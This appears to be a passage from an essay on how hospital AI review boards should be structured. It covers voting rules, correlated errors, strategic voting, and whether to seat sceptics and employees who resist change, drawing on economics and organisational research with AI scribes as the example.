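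In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used the binomial formula to compare ways of organising decisions. They found that a chain of reviewers, each of whom sees only what the previous one approved, accepts the same proposals as a unanimous committee. An organisation can therefore have a unanimity rule without realising it. If a scribe needs separate approval from privacy, security, legal, clinical and finance staff, any of them can stop it. In the example, the chain needs an average of 2.8 reviews per proposal instead of five, but it still rejects two-thirds of the sound proposals.

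Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on 609 mutual funds and more than 150,000 decisions to buy stocks. Funds that let any one manager buy a stock bought an average of 26 a quarter, compared with 16 at funds that required agreement. They also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, as the formula predicts. Csaszar controlled for size, risk and type of investment, but funds choose their own structures, so some of the difference may have other causes.

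### A sceptic or a constant refuser in the fifth seat

A sceptic doubts that a proposed use will work or is worth its risks, but can be persuaded by evidence. Let one such member replace one of the five, voting yes on half of sound proposals and a tenth of unsound ones. Under majority rule, the fifth vote matters only when the other four are split two against two:

P(approve) = P(at least 3 of the other 4 vote yes) + P(exactly 2 do) × P(the fifth member votes yes)

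- sound proposals: 0.8192 + 0.1536 × 0.5 = 0.896
- unsound proposals: 0.0837 + 0.2646 × 0.1 = 0.110

If the fifth member instead always votes no, the last term disappears, leaving 81.9 per cent and 8.4 per cent. A member who always votes no is an extreme case, because many people who resist a change will accept it once somebody deals with their particular concern.

The table gives the percentage of sound proposals approved, followed by the percentage of unsound ones.

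| Fifth member | Majority (3 of 5) | 4 of 5 | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 94.2 / 16.3 | 73.7 / 3.1 | 32.8 / 0.2 |
| Sceptic | 89.6 / 11.0 | 61.4 / 1.6 | 20.5 / 0.1 |
| Constant refuser | 81.9 / 8.4 | 41.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 |

A majority can absorb a constant refuser, while under unanimity the same person ends all use of AI. If 70 per cent of proposals are sound and all mistakes count equally, both replacements make the board worse. Under majority rule it decides correctly 91.1 per cent of the time with five similar members, 89.4 per cent with the sceptic and 84.8 per cent with the refuser. In this model, either seat can be worth having only if a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. (The model leaves out anything a sceptic contributes by changing other members' minds.)

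### How much harm justifies a stricter board

Let the benefit of approving a sound use be 1 and the harm of a wrong approval be H. A wrong rejection then costs 1, the lost benefit. With 70 per cent of proposals sound, replacing an ordinary member under majority rule has these effects per 100 proposals:

| New fifth member | Sound approvals lost | Wrong approvals avoided | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|---|
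| Sceptic | 70 × (0.942 − 0.896) = 3.2 | 30 × (0.163 − 0.110) = 1.6 | About 2.0 |
| Constant refuser | 70 × (0.942 − 0.819) = 8.6 | 30 × (0.163 − 0.084) = 2.4 | About 3.6 |

Giving a seat to a sceptic is worthwhile when a wrong approval does more than about twice as much harm as a sound approval does good. Giving it to a member who always refuses is worthwhile only when the harm is more than about 3.6 times the good, and is better than giving it to a sceptic only when the harm is more than about 6.8 times the good.

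Even then, the board would do better to keep five ordinary members and require four votes. Requiring the fourth vote changes the result only when exactly three members vote yes, which happens for 20.5 per cent of sound proposals and 13.2 per cent of unsound ones. The change is therefore worthwhile if 30 × 0.132 × H exceeds 70 × 0.205, which again means an H above about 3.6. Above that point, requiring four votes always gains two-thirds more than seating the refuser. By Sah and Stiglitz's general condition, unanimity is the best rule for these five members only when H exceeds about 34.

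A sceptic and a strict rule also overlap in their effects. Giving a sceptic a seat is worthwhile above a threshold of 2.0 under majority rule, about 19 if the board already requires four votes, and about 177 under unanimity.

All these figures depend on the share of proposals that are sound. If earlier screening has removed most of the bad ones and 90 per cent are sound, the sceptic's break-even point under majority rule rises from 2.0 to 7.8. If only half are sound, it falls to 0.9. Few boards know their error rates this precisely, but they can often tell whether a wrong approval would be an inconvenience or a disaster.

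A board can use different rules for different decisions. In *Catching outliers*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found that investment committees at major venture capital firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment, but required a majority for later ones. The firms said they let one partner decide in order to catch unusual successes that a majority might reject. A hospital board could similarly let one or two members approve a four-week trial of an AI scribe in one clinic, where staff can check every note and easily stop using it. The board could then require four votes out of five before all the hospital's doctors use the scribe.

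### When members are wrong together

The calculations so far assume that members make their mistakes independently. In practice, they have often read the same vendor report, attended the same demonstration and trained in similar places. A secret ballot does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes can be correlated even when voters don't influence each other, because they share evidence and ways of thinking.

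Suppose the vendor's test report is misleading for one unsound proposal in five. Each member votes yes on those proposals with probability 0.9, and on the other unsound proposals with probability 0.15. Each member still wrongly votes for 30 per cent of unsound proposals on average (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3), but members now tend to make their mistakes on the same proposals.

| Unsound proposals approved | Independent mistakes | Shared report |
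|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| Unanimity | 0.2% | 11.8% |

Requiring unanimity loses most of its protective effect because the five members largely rely on the same report. Adding more members who rely on that report would not help much, since a majority on a board of any size would still approve about 20 per cent of unsound proposals, namely those with misleading reports.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated committee is worth, judged by how much its share of yes votes varies:

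effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two members' votes. In the example it is about 0.43 for unsound proposals, so the five members are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more members would not raise that figure above 2.3. The formula does not give the error rate, which depends on whether the shared influence pushes members towards the wrong answer.

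Members can also copy a colleague's vote. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of groups with an opinion leader, correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of majority voting. In the extreme case, where the other four members always copy the head of technology, the board approves 80 per cent of sound proposals and 30 per cent of unsound ones whatever its rule, because only one person is judging them. Voting simultaneously makes copying harder. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees switched from sequential to simultaneous voting in 2007, a change examined in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

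Using different sources can offset some of this. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that majorities can become more accurate when different groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. But the decision rule determines how much one independent member can help. If the sceptic ignores the vendor's report and still approves only a tenth of unsound proposals, wrong approvals under unanimity fall from 11.8 to 1.3 per cent. Under majority rule they fall only from 22.0 to 20.8 per cent, because the other four usually outvote the sceptic. A board that decides by majority would do better to commission a second test and show the results to everyone.

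Shared errors also change how a chair should interpret the vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is almost always right, yet at least two will disagree with the rest in 61 per cent of cases. The same mathematics applies to people, so some dissent is normal on a good board, though a very close vote is still a reason for less confidence.

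A unanimous yes, by contrast, can be less reassuring than it looks. When the five members judge independently, a proposal they all approve has a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsound. With the shared report, if votes on sound proposals are still independent, the chance rises to 13 per cent. *When Consensus Acquits* extends this reasoning to courts where someone may have captured the judges, and argues that the best rule can be to acquit when they unanimously convict. It gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example. A review board need not reject every proposal that all its members like, but before a unanimous approval of a high-risk use takes effect, the chair could ask members what evidence they had that did not come from the vendor.

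### Members who adjust their votes to the rule

The binomial formula treats each member's vote as fixed, but people may vote differently when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) recognised in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine.

Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only if all the others vote yes. A member with doubts about a scribe might reason that, when her vote matters, her four colleagues have all judged the scribe sound and are probably right. In the example with independent judgements, a proposal that four members favour and one doubts is 97 per cent likely to be sound. She should therefore vote yes despite her doubts, unless H is above about 34. This is strategic voting, which requires neither dishonesty nor disagreement about aims.

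If her colleagues reason in the same way, though, their yes votes no longer mean what she assumed. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that, for this reason, a jury that must be unanimous to convict may have a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. On the five-member board, suppose H is 10. Members with doubts would then vote yes about 18 per cent of the time, the rate at which a doubtful member does equally well by voting yes or no. Unanimity would approve 1.4 per cent of unsound proposals instead of 0.2 per cent, and 40.7 per cent of sound ones instead of 32.8 per cent, so it would be less strict than it appears but would still reject most sound proposals.

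Experiments have found this behaviour, though its effect on group decisions is less clear. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private information. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved much as the theory predicted, but the groups' decisions did not fully match it.

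Piezunka and Schilke, in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, ran ten experiments on investment decisions. In one, 140 business students in small teams each voted on nine start-ups. They voted yes on an average of 2.86 companies when one yes vote was enough for the team to invest, and 3.89 when two were needed. People were more careful with a vote that could commit the whole team. The paper also describes Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm that wanted to invest more and so let any one committee member approve a deal. Members became much less inclined to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect the firm wanted.

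The same thing could happen to a hospital that relaxes its rule to speed up AI adoption. It should compare both individual votes and the number of approvals before and after the change. The board could also ask members to write down, before they vote, how likely a tool is to work and how bad a failure would be. Those estimates would show whether members had changed their judgement of the tools or only how they voted.

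Fear of blame can also distort votes. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models experts who lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that later fails, such as a drug that proves fatal. A member who is blamed for wrong approvals but not for wrong rejections has a reason to vote no on a proposal she thinks is sound. Reviewing a sample of rejected proposals each year would make wrong rejections more visible and the blame less one-sided.

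### Advice, vote, veto and the right to escalate

Committee members can hold different powers. An advisory member can speak but not vote. A voting member has a vote that counts equally with the others. A member with a veto can stop a proposal that the rest would approve. A member who can force escalation can send the proposal to someone more senior, such as the accountable executive, who then decides.

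The sceptic from the example can have any of these powers. In every row below, approval needs a majority of five voting members. In the first row, all five are ordinary members, and the sceptic's advice changes nobody's vote. In the other rows, the sceptic is one of the five. The escalation row assumes that the sceptic escalates every proposal that passes against the sceptic's vote, and that the executive judges each one independently and as accurately as an ordinary member.

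| The sceptic's power | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Escalations per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 94.2% | 16.3% | 0 |
| Vote | 89.6% | 11.0% | 0 |
| Vote and escalation | 81.4% | 5.7% | 31 |
| Vote and veto | 48.6% | 3.5% | 0 |

Escalation leads to almost half as many fewer wrong approvals as a simple vote, and it loses far fewer sound projects than a veto. Ignoring the executive's time, escalation is better than a simple vote when H is above about 3.6, and a veto is better than escalation only when H is above about 34. However, escalation would take a lot of the executive's time, because nearly a third of all proposals would get a second review. If the person in the seat always refused, 60 out of 100 proposals would get one, whereas a veto would let that person stop every proposal.

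The benefit of escalation also depends on who reviews the case. An executive who has a target for AI adoption, or who sees only the project owner's summary, may repeat the majority's mistake. The member who escalates should be able to state the objection in her own words and attach the evidence.

Advice is more useful than the table suggests when decision-makers listen to it, but they don't have to, as Axon's treatment of its ethics board showed. A veto suits narrow questions where one member has clear expertise and a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, a hospital's privacy officer could have a veto over sending identifiable recordings to a vendor that keeps them, but not over whether an AI scribe saves enough time to be worth buying.

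For most other seats, a vote with a limited right to escalate is probably best. A charter could allow each member three escalations a year, require the member to state in writing the harm and the evidence that would settle the matter, and give the executive ten working days to answer. The project should wait during those ten days, since a hospital cannot take back recordings that a vendor has already copied.

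## Arguments for and against seating sceptics and people who resist change

A committee that reviews AI can have one permanent member whose role is to object, or its members can take turns. Wicklund (2024), in *AI NOW Panelists Offer Advice on Creating a Governance Committee*, reports that hospital executives suggested both approaches on a panel run by HealthLeaders, a trade publication. Jason Hill, chief innovation officer of Ochsner Health, wanted seven to 12 members, drawn from finance, legal and compliance, ethics, behavioural science, clinical care and technology. He wanted one of them to be "a little bit of a contrarian", so that the hospital would not buy things just because they were new. Marc Paradis of Northwell Holdings wanted a different member at each meeting to be the "10th person", who looks at the project from the opposite side.

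Hill's arrangement can produce authentic dissent, in which the person objecting holds the opposing view, while Paradis's produces a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preference whatever her own view. Rotation gives everyone practice in criticism and keeps any one member from getting a reputation as the obstacle. But the member whose turn it is may know little about the tool, and she has no reason to keep looking for faults once the meeting ends. A standing member can build up knowledge, though colleagues may learn to discount what she says. Recruiting a "contrarian" is also risky, because someone who disagrees by temperament will object to good and bad tools alike, and her objections won't help her colleagues tell them apart.

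### Four kinds of objector

People who object to the same tool can want very different things. Four members might all oppose an ambient scribe:

| Member | Objection | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Doubter of the evidence | The vendor tested the scribe in quiet rooms, and our clinics are noisy | A good result in a noisy clinic |
| Defender of a professional standard | Writing the note is part of thinking about the patient | A way of working that keeps the standard, such as doctors writing the diagnosis themselves |
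| Person whose job is at stake | The hospital will need fewer medical typists | A guarantee of other work |
| Opponent of AI on principle | No machine should listen to a consultation | Probably nothing the hospital can offer |

A sceptic doubts the AI system but can be persuaded by evidence, while a change-resistant member opposes the change itself. A person can be both. For example, a typist who has corrected doctors' notes for 20 years may fear for her job and also know which mistakes the software will make.

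It is hard to tell sceptics from people who resist change just by listening to them. Kotter and Schlesinger (1979), in *Choosing Strategies for Change*, describe a manufacturer whose personnel counsellors had long acted as confidants to its production workers. A new appraisal system required the counsellors to send supervisors a written evaluation of each worker every six months. They argued publicly that the system was bad for the company, and privately pressed the personnel vice president until he changed it significantly. Kotter and Schlesinger treat this as self-interest, but the counsellors could equally have been defending a professional standard, since workers will confide less in someone who grades them. A committee will usually do better to ask whether an objection is true, and how to check it, than to guess at the motive.

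### Why employees resist AI

Recent research suggests that many employees resist AI for reasons that a better accuracy test would not remove. *Overcoming the Organizational Barriers to AI Adoption* (Li, Zhu and Hua, 2025) uses survey data and case studies to argue that fear of replacement, rigid workflows and entrenched power structures derail AI projects even at companies with advanced tools. *The People, Processes, and Politics of AI ROI*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the article, adds that employees fear looking less competent. Fear of losing status can be stronger than fear of losing a job, and some professionals hide their use of AI from colleagues who might think them lazy.

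Li and colleagues also describe managers whose influence depends on the size of their teams and who may quietly block automation that would shrink those teams. The review board member who resists change may therefore be a department head who already has a seat, rather than the nurse or typist people usually have in mind.

For *The 5 faces of human readiness for AI adoption*, Timis and Khilji analysed social media posts and held interviews in several industries. They distinguish five attitudes to AI: enthusiastic, curious, cautious, sceptical and opposed. Sceptics want empirical proof before they change how they work, while the opposed fear job losses or surveillance. Timis and Khilji suggest controlled trials for sceptics and a direct response to the fears of the opposed. They also found people who complied with AI policies in public but mocked, delayed or worked around the tools in private.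 Even some enthusiasts whose job was to introduce AI had private doubts that it would work. Posts and interviews can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common each one is in a particular workplace.

Consultants' surveys warrant more caution, because the firms sell help with the problems they measure. Lovich, Meier and Taylor, in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, report a Boston Consulting Group survey in which leaders overestimated employees' enthusiasm for AI more than twofold. Three-quarters of executives thought their company was centred on its employees, but only 23 per cent of non-managerial staff agreed. The article also reports that such companies are seven times more likely to succeed with AI, but this is a correlation, and staff may think better of a company whose projects are going well. Leaders don't overestimate enthusiasm everywhere. In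 Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's German survey, managers were less likely than works council members to think that employees' acceptance of AI was high.

### Facts that enthusiasts miss

The simplest argument for seating sceptics has three premises: the people proposing the tool do not know some facts that matter to the decision, sceptics are more likely to know or mention those facts, and giving sceptics a seat will bring the facts into the discussion in time to affect the decision.

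The premise that proposers lack facts is well supported. Kotter and Schlesinger describe a bank president who learned from a staff analysis that the bank could lose up to $10 million on its property loans, and that the possible losses were growing by 20 per cent a month. Within a week he had a plan to reorganise the section responsible. He kept the analysis from nearly everyone because he worried about the bank's share price. The employees resisted fiercely, and three good people left. The president hadn't known that the section was already introducing a programme to reduce the losses, and the employees didn't know why he was in a hurry. Kotter and Schlesinger conclude that resistance is good for an organisation when the resisters' analysis is more accurate than the managers', but nobody knows in advance whose analysis will be more accurate.

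The premise about sceptics is weaker. The bank's employees knew about the programme because they worked on it, not because they were sceptical. A nurse who likes the scribe can also notice that it leaves out patients' allergies. Doubt probably gives people a reason to look for such errors and report them, whereas an enthusiast might regard them as early problems that will pass.

Giving sceptics a seat doesn't guarantee that anyone will use what they know. Hood and Bartunek (2022), in *Encouraging employees' active feedback & participation when rolling out major changes*, cite Boeing, where employees had identified the system problem in the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Boeing did not give enough weight to what those employees knew.

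### Disagreement as a reason to gather evidence

A sceptic may be useful even if she knows nothing that her colleagues don't. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) proves this in a model with one adviser and one decision-maker. Both want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser can work to find evidence and then reveal or withhold it, but cannot falsify it.

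In a simple version, a hospital has to decide how widely to use a scribe. The chair's best guess at the right scale is 0 and the adviser's is μ, where a negative number means a smaller rollout than the chair has in mind. Each attaches a variance of 1 to the guess. A trial would give a result with an error variance of 1, so both would move halfway from their guess to the result, and their disagreement would halve. The adviser may also have a private interest, b, in a larger or smaller rollout whatever the facts are. If everyone sees the result, Che and Kartik's formula for what the trial is worth to the adviser becomes:

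value of a trial = 0.5 + 0.75μ² + bμ

The 0.5 is the benefit everyone gets from knowing more. The second term is the adviser's benefit from persuasion, since she expects the result to move the chair towards her own view. The last term appears only when she has both a different opinion and a private interest.

| Adviser | μ | b | Value of a trial | Disagreement left after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
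| Agrees with the chair | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Doubts the scribe | −1 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Fears for her job, otherwise agrees with the chair | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| Fears for her job and doubts the scribe | −1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.0 |
| Fears for her job but rates the scribe more highly than the chair does | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The sceptical adviser has two and a half times as much to gain from a trial as the adviser who agrees with the chair, so she will work harder to get one. The adviser who only fears for her job gains no more from a trial than the one who agrees, because she doesn't expect the facts to help her.

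The last column matters when only the adviser sees the result. If she and the chair would still disagree after the trial, she has a reason to hide some results. A doubter would keep quiet about a mildly favourable result but report a very favourable one, because it would persuade her too. A chair who understands this will treat the doubter's silence as a hint that the scribe is better than the doubter claims, which gives the doubter another reason to find evidence. In the last row, the adviser's interest and her opinion cancel out, so she would report everything. For this reason, a typist who admires the software that threatens her job may be an unusually honest source.

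Che and Kartik show that a chair who can choose among advisers should always prefer one whose opinion differs at least slightly from the chair's to one who fully agrees. This does not mean more disagreement is always better, because advisers who disagree more work harder to find evidence but also withhold more of it. The result does not extend to slight differences of interest. In one of their numerical examples, an adviser with a private interest was worth less to the decision-maker than an impartial one unless the interest was large.

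Che and Kartik also find that handing the decision to the adviser weakens her incentive to gather evidence, since she no longer has to persuade anyone. This is an argument against giving a sceptic a veto, because a member who can block an AI scribe alone has little need to find out whether it works.

The model leaves out some things that matter on a real board. On a committee of 12, each adviser may leave the others to gather evidence. A sceptic who has no time or money for a trial will gather none, however strong her incentive. The withholding problem has a fairly easy remedy. If the board commissions the trial and sends the results to all its members, the sceptic can't hide them, and she still has a reason to ask for the trial and to insist that it includes noisy clinics.

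### Decisions that must convince reluctant staff

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a different relationship, in which one person chooses a project and another carries it out. Suppose a hospital's chief medical officer likes a particular AI scribe. If the doctors like it too, she can choose it on weak evidence and they will still use it with enthusiasm. If they would rather type their own notes, she can expect them to use it half-heartedly unless the evidence convinces them, so she has a reason to follow the evidence over her own taste. Her choice also becomes more credible, because doctors who know she would not force an unpopular tool on them without good evidence can take the choice itself as a sign that such evidence exists.

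The drawback is that people work less hard on a project they dislike. Better decisions may make up for this when the evidence is good, but when there is hardly any evidence, morale suffers and the hospital's decisions are no better.

A related study of company data offers some indirect support. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, count top executives as independent of the chief executive if they joined the company before the chief executive. Firms with a smaller share of such executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions, even when the researchers controlled for board independence. This may be because independent executives restrain a chief executive who has a bad idea. But joining early is only a rough sign of independence, and a company may replace its executives because profits are already falling.

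This argument alone doesn't require giving anybody a seat. Doctors can leave a scribe switched off whether or not one of them sits on the board, and a chief medical officer who knows this already has a reason to be careful. But a seat for a doctor helps the officer learn of doctors' objections before signing the contract. This is especially useful if, as Timis and Khilji found, employees tend to hide their resistance by appearing to comply.

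### The doubter's approval

Colleagues may trust a tool more if a known doubter has approved it. The voting example, in which 70 per cent of proposals are sound, gives a measure of the difference. Because the sceptic seldom approves an unsound proposal, her approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound to 92 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for an ordinary member's. Her refusal is less informative, lowering the chance to 56 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary member's. A member who rejects every proposal gives colleagues no information about which ones are sound.

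A sceptic's approval is good evidence for a tool only if the sceptic has examined it and was free to refuse it. Approval can persuade people even when neither is true. Kotter and Schlesinger describe a division manager who invited the corporate vice president for human relations, a close friend of the company's president, to help diagnose the division's problems. The vice president was too busy to do much of the analysis, but attending the key meetings committed him to the conclusions. The president initially disliked some of the resulting proposals, but after talking to his friend he did not block them. The vice president's support got the proposals through, but it was poor evidence that they were good.

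A sceptic who approves several tools may also lose the reputation that made her approval valuable. Her colleagues on the board know what persuaded her, but other staff see only that the hospital's best-known critic now agrees with management, and some will suppose that she has abandoned her principles. The hospital can reduce this problem by telling staff what she asked for and what changed as a result. A statement that she approved a tool after the vendor agreed to delete recordings within a week is more convincing than her name on a list.

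### Resistance as feedback

Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008), in *Resistance to Change*, argue that managers help to cause resistance by what they do and fail to do, and that resistance can be useful in making a change. Managers often treat it instead as a fault in the people who resist. In an example from an insurance company, described by Ford and Ford (2009) in *Decoding Resistance to Change*, whether employees were resisting depended largely on which manager was describing them. Three managers each told their staff about a new performance system. One got many questions and called them "push back", another got silence and called it "stonewalling", and the third got many questions and thought the meeting had gone well.

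Ford and Ford also describe Harold, the chief operating officer of a manufacturer, who wanted to merge his design engineers with the engineers who planned equipment purchases at the plants. Eric, who managed the plant engineers, objected throughout a meeting about the plan, but so vaguely that Harold became reluctant to let him speak. In private, Eric explained that his team belonged with the plants, and that the head of maintenance would leave with some of his best mechanics if the merger separated them from the plant engineers. When Harold asked for an alternative, Eric proposed a half-day meeting of all the engineering teams every two weeks. Harold found that this met his aims better than the merger would have.

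Eric had a personal motive, because he didn't want a new boss, but he also knew something that Harold needed to know. He revealed it only in a private conversation. A chair could likewise speak privately with a committee member who objects strongly but struggles to explain why.

Hood and Bartunek similarly argue that active responses of any kind are better than passive ones. Employees who agree without asking questions can leave problems undiscovered until the change is under way. In one study they describe, a team of programmers welcomed a plan to collect stories from their software's users. When the stories seemed likely to expose disagreements within the team, the programmers lost interest and went back to their old methods, though they still supported the idea in theory.

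The evidence for this is mostly cases, many from consulting work, in which somebody listened to a resister and the plan improved. The cases do not show how often a resister's alternative would have been worse. Ford and Ford acknowledge that resistance can be irrational and self-serving, and say they have seen many people resist a change only because it didn't suit them. They argue that the reason doesn't really matter. That is fair advice about whom to listen to, but the reason matters a great deal when an organisation decides who gets a vote.

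Some objections also have causes that a seat on a committee would not fix. When the head of a vehicle service organisation proposed new satellite navigation and communications equipment, the organisation's supervisors objected even though they wanted it. They were angry that a previous manager had promised four employees promotions and pay rises and never delivered them. The head apologised and got the four employees the promised titles and the best rises the budget allowed.

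### Delay, bargaining and tokenism

Seating objectors takes time, which has to be weighed against the arguments for including them. Kotter and Schlesinger warn that participation can be very slow and can produce a poor plan if participants lack the knowledge to design a good one. Paradis told the HealthLeaders panel that withholding a useful technology can also harm patients.

But leaving people out may only move the delay to later in the project. Ford and Ford describe a hospital IT executive who regularly briefed her fellow executives about new registration and insurance systems and assumed they would brief their staff. They hadn't, and the launch meetings became so contentious that she had to postpone the rollout and explain the changes herself. A board can limit the delay by setting a date for the decision and asking objectors to name their evidence well before then.

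The risk of bargaining is a more serious objection, because it can defeat a good proposal. In another of Kotter and Schlesinger's cases, a company president wanted a new vice president to take charge of product planning. The existing vice presidents for marketing, engineering and production would have lost much of their power over new products. Within two months each had found six or seven reasons why the plan might not work, and the president shelved it. Kotter and Schlesinger also warn that a manager who shows he will negotiate to avoid resistance invites a kind of blackmail.

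A review board can keep questions about a tool separate from questions about employment. The board should judge whether an AI scribe makes dangerous mistakes, while the personnel department and the staff's representatives work out what happens to the typists. A typist should not have to invent safety objections to protect her job. When a decision would directly eliminate a member's job or shrink her department, she should explain what she knows but not vote, just as the head of technology should not vote on a system he chose.

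The opposite danger is tokenism. Hood and Bartunek describe how Avinor, Norway's state-owned airport company, announced in 2003 that it urgently needed to cut costs. Employees and unions accepted this at first, partly because managers had set up ways for staff to help plan the savings. Support collapsed when the final plan included extensive layoffs and closures but not the employees' suggestions. By 2006 management had carried out about 80 per cent of the changes, but not the rest, which should have saved the most money. Layoffs on that scale might have provoked a revolt however well managers had listened, but inviting suggestions and then dropping them gave employees a second grievance.

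### Co-optation

A manager can also give a critic a seat to quiet her. Sociologists call this co-optation, and the idea goes back to Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal development agency. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power. Selznick saw that co-opted groups can also change the organisation. The agency gained the support of powerful local farming interests by bringing them in, and those interests then reshaped its policies.

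Kotter and Schlesinger distinguish co-optation, in which a manager wants only someone's endorsement, from participation, in which the manager wants advice. They regard co-optation as cheap and quick but risky. People who feel tricked may resist more than if the manager had done nothing, and a co-opted member may use their new influence against the organisation's interests.

Some of the best evidence that co-optation can silence a group comes from rural China. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale University, studied villages there using case studies, an experiment and a national dataset. He argues that community leaders who joined local political institutions helped the state to control their own groups, rather than giving villagers a stronger voice. The state could then requisition land and enforce family planning with less collective protest. A hospital differs from a one-party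 state because nurses who distrust their representative can usually say so, but co-optation doesn't depend entirely on force. People who trust a leader may stop organising once that leader joins an institution, which then faces less opposition.

The timing of a sceptic's appointment is often the clearest sign of whether she will have influence. If a hospital appoints its loudest critic while it is still comparing AI scribes, she can affect which one it buys or whether it buys any. Once it has signed a three-year contract, she can influence little except her colleagues' opinion of the product. Another sign is whether she may explain her disagreement to the staff who trust her. If she may not, the board benefits from her reputation and she gets little in return.

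### The case for a committee of the willing

The main argument against seating sceptics is that people who lead a change should believe in it. In *HBR's 10 Must Reads on Change Management*, Kotter advises leaders to form a "powerful guiding coalition" early on, one that has enough power to lead the change and can work as a team. A group that keeps reopening the question of whether to change will struggle to set a direction, and staff who see its members arguing may wait to find out who wins.

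The argument is persuasive when applied to people who carry out a decision the organisation has already made, but much less so when applied to people who decide whether a tool is safe. A hospital can have a review board that includes a sceptic decide whether to use an AI scribe and on what conditions, and then have a team of willing clinicians introduce it. The sceptic doesn't need to join the rollout team, but somebody has to tell the review board if the conditions aren't working.

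Willing people can also find faults if somebody makes it their job. Hood and Bartunek describe a restructuring at Lego, which moved to self-managing teams and greatly changed the work of its middle managers. A researcher, Lotte Lüscher, held "sparring" sessions in which the managers worked through difficulties such as how to answer for the results of teams they no longer closely controlled. The managers had accepted that the change would happen but still identified serious problems with it, and the company then introduced it smoothly. For a low-risk tool, a willing group that holds sessions like these may need no sceptic. For a high-risk tool, the method has a gap, because people discussing how to make an AI scribe work are unlikely to conclude that the hospital shouldn't have one.

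### Terms that make the seat useful

The first decision is who selects the sceptic. A project owner will probably pick someone mild, while staff holding an election may prefer a candidate who promises to refuse everything. Instead, the people who would use the tool could nominate several colleagues, and a chair with no target for AI adoption could choose among them. The chair should ask each nominee what evidence would persuade them to approve the tool. A nominee who can answer is a good candidate for a voting seat. The board can still invite the others to speak as witnesses, since they may have objections it should hear. Someone opposed on principle will often be more useful in a debate about general policy, such as whether the hospital should record consultations at all, than in the review of one product.

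The sceptic needs the same information as the project's supporters before the organisation commits itself, including the full trial results as well as the vendor's summary. She also needs permission to talk to the staff who took part, and she should be able to add a question to a trial before it starts. If she thinks the scribe will mishear patients with strong accents, including such patients from the beginning is much cheaper than repeating the trial.

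The sceptic also needs protection from reprisal. Hood describes working at a company where a manager changed procedures so that the company could claim to have done more work for a large client than it had. She felt that the company's culture left her no way to object. She ignored the instruction and carried on honestly. She was eventually removed from the project and became keener to leave, and the company never heard what was wrong. A charter can reduce the risk of reprisal by keeping the project owner out of the sceptic's appraisal and by requiring the trustees' approval to remove her early. It should also give her someone outside the project's chain of command to complain to. These rules will not stop colleagues from excluding her socially, so how the chair treats her also matters.

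When the board overrules a sceptical member, the minutes should record her objection, her evidence and a checkable prediction. She might predict that doctors will spend more than 20 minutes a day correcting an AI scribe's notes. Six months later, the board can compare this with the usage data. If she was right, the board has a reason to review the approval and listen to her more carefully next time. If she is repeatedly wrong, her colleagues can fairly give her doubts less weight because of her record, rather than because she is difficult.

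Finally, the seat should have a fixed term. A sceptic who stays for many years may come to see tools as the rest of the board does, or may feel obliged to keep objecting because everyone expects it. Two years is long enough to see how the first tools she judged turned out. If she keeps working in the clinic, she will also know how her colleagues use them.

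## What experiments show about dissent in groups

Much of the case for giving a sceptic a seat depends on the claim that disagreement brings out facts a group would otherwise miss. Psychologists have tested this claim mainly with the hidden profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows.

Suppose four members of a hospital board are choosing between two ambient scribes. All four know the same three advantages of the first scribe, and each knows one drawback that the others don't. The second scribe has one advantage, which everyone knows, and no drawbacks. If each fact counts equally, every member scores the first scribe at 3 − 1 = 2 and the second at 1. With all the facts, the first would score 3 − 4 = −1, so members who only compare preferences will agree to buy the worse scribe.

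Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts. Only 18 per cent did when Stasser and Titus divided the facts among members. Other researchers have replicated this failure several times.

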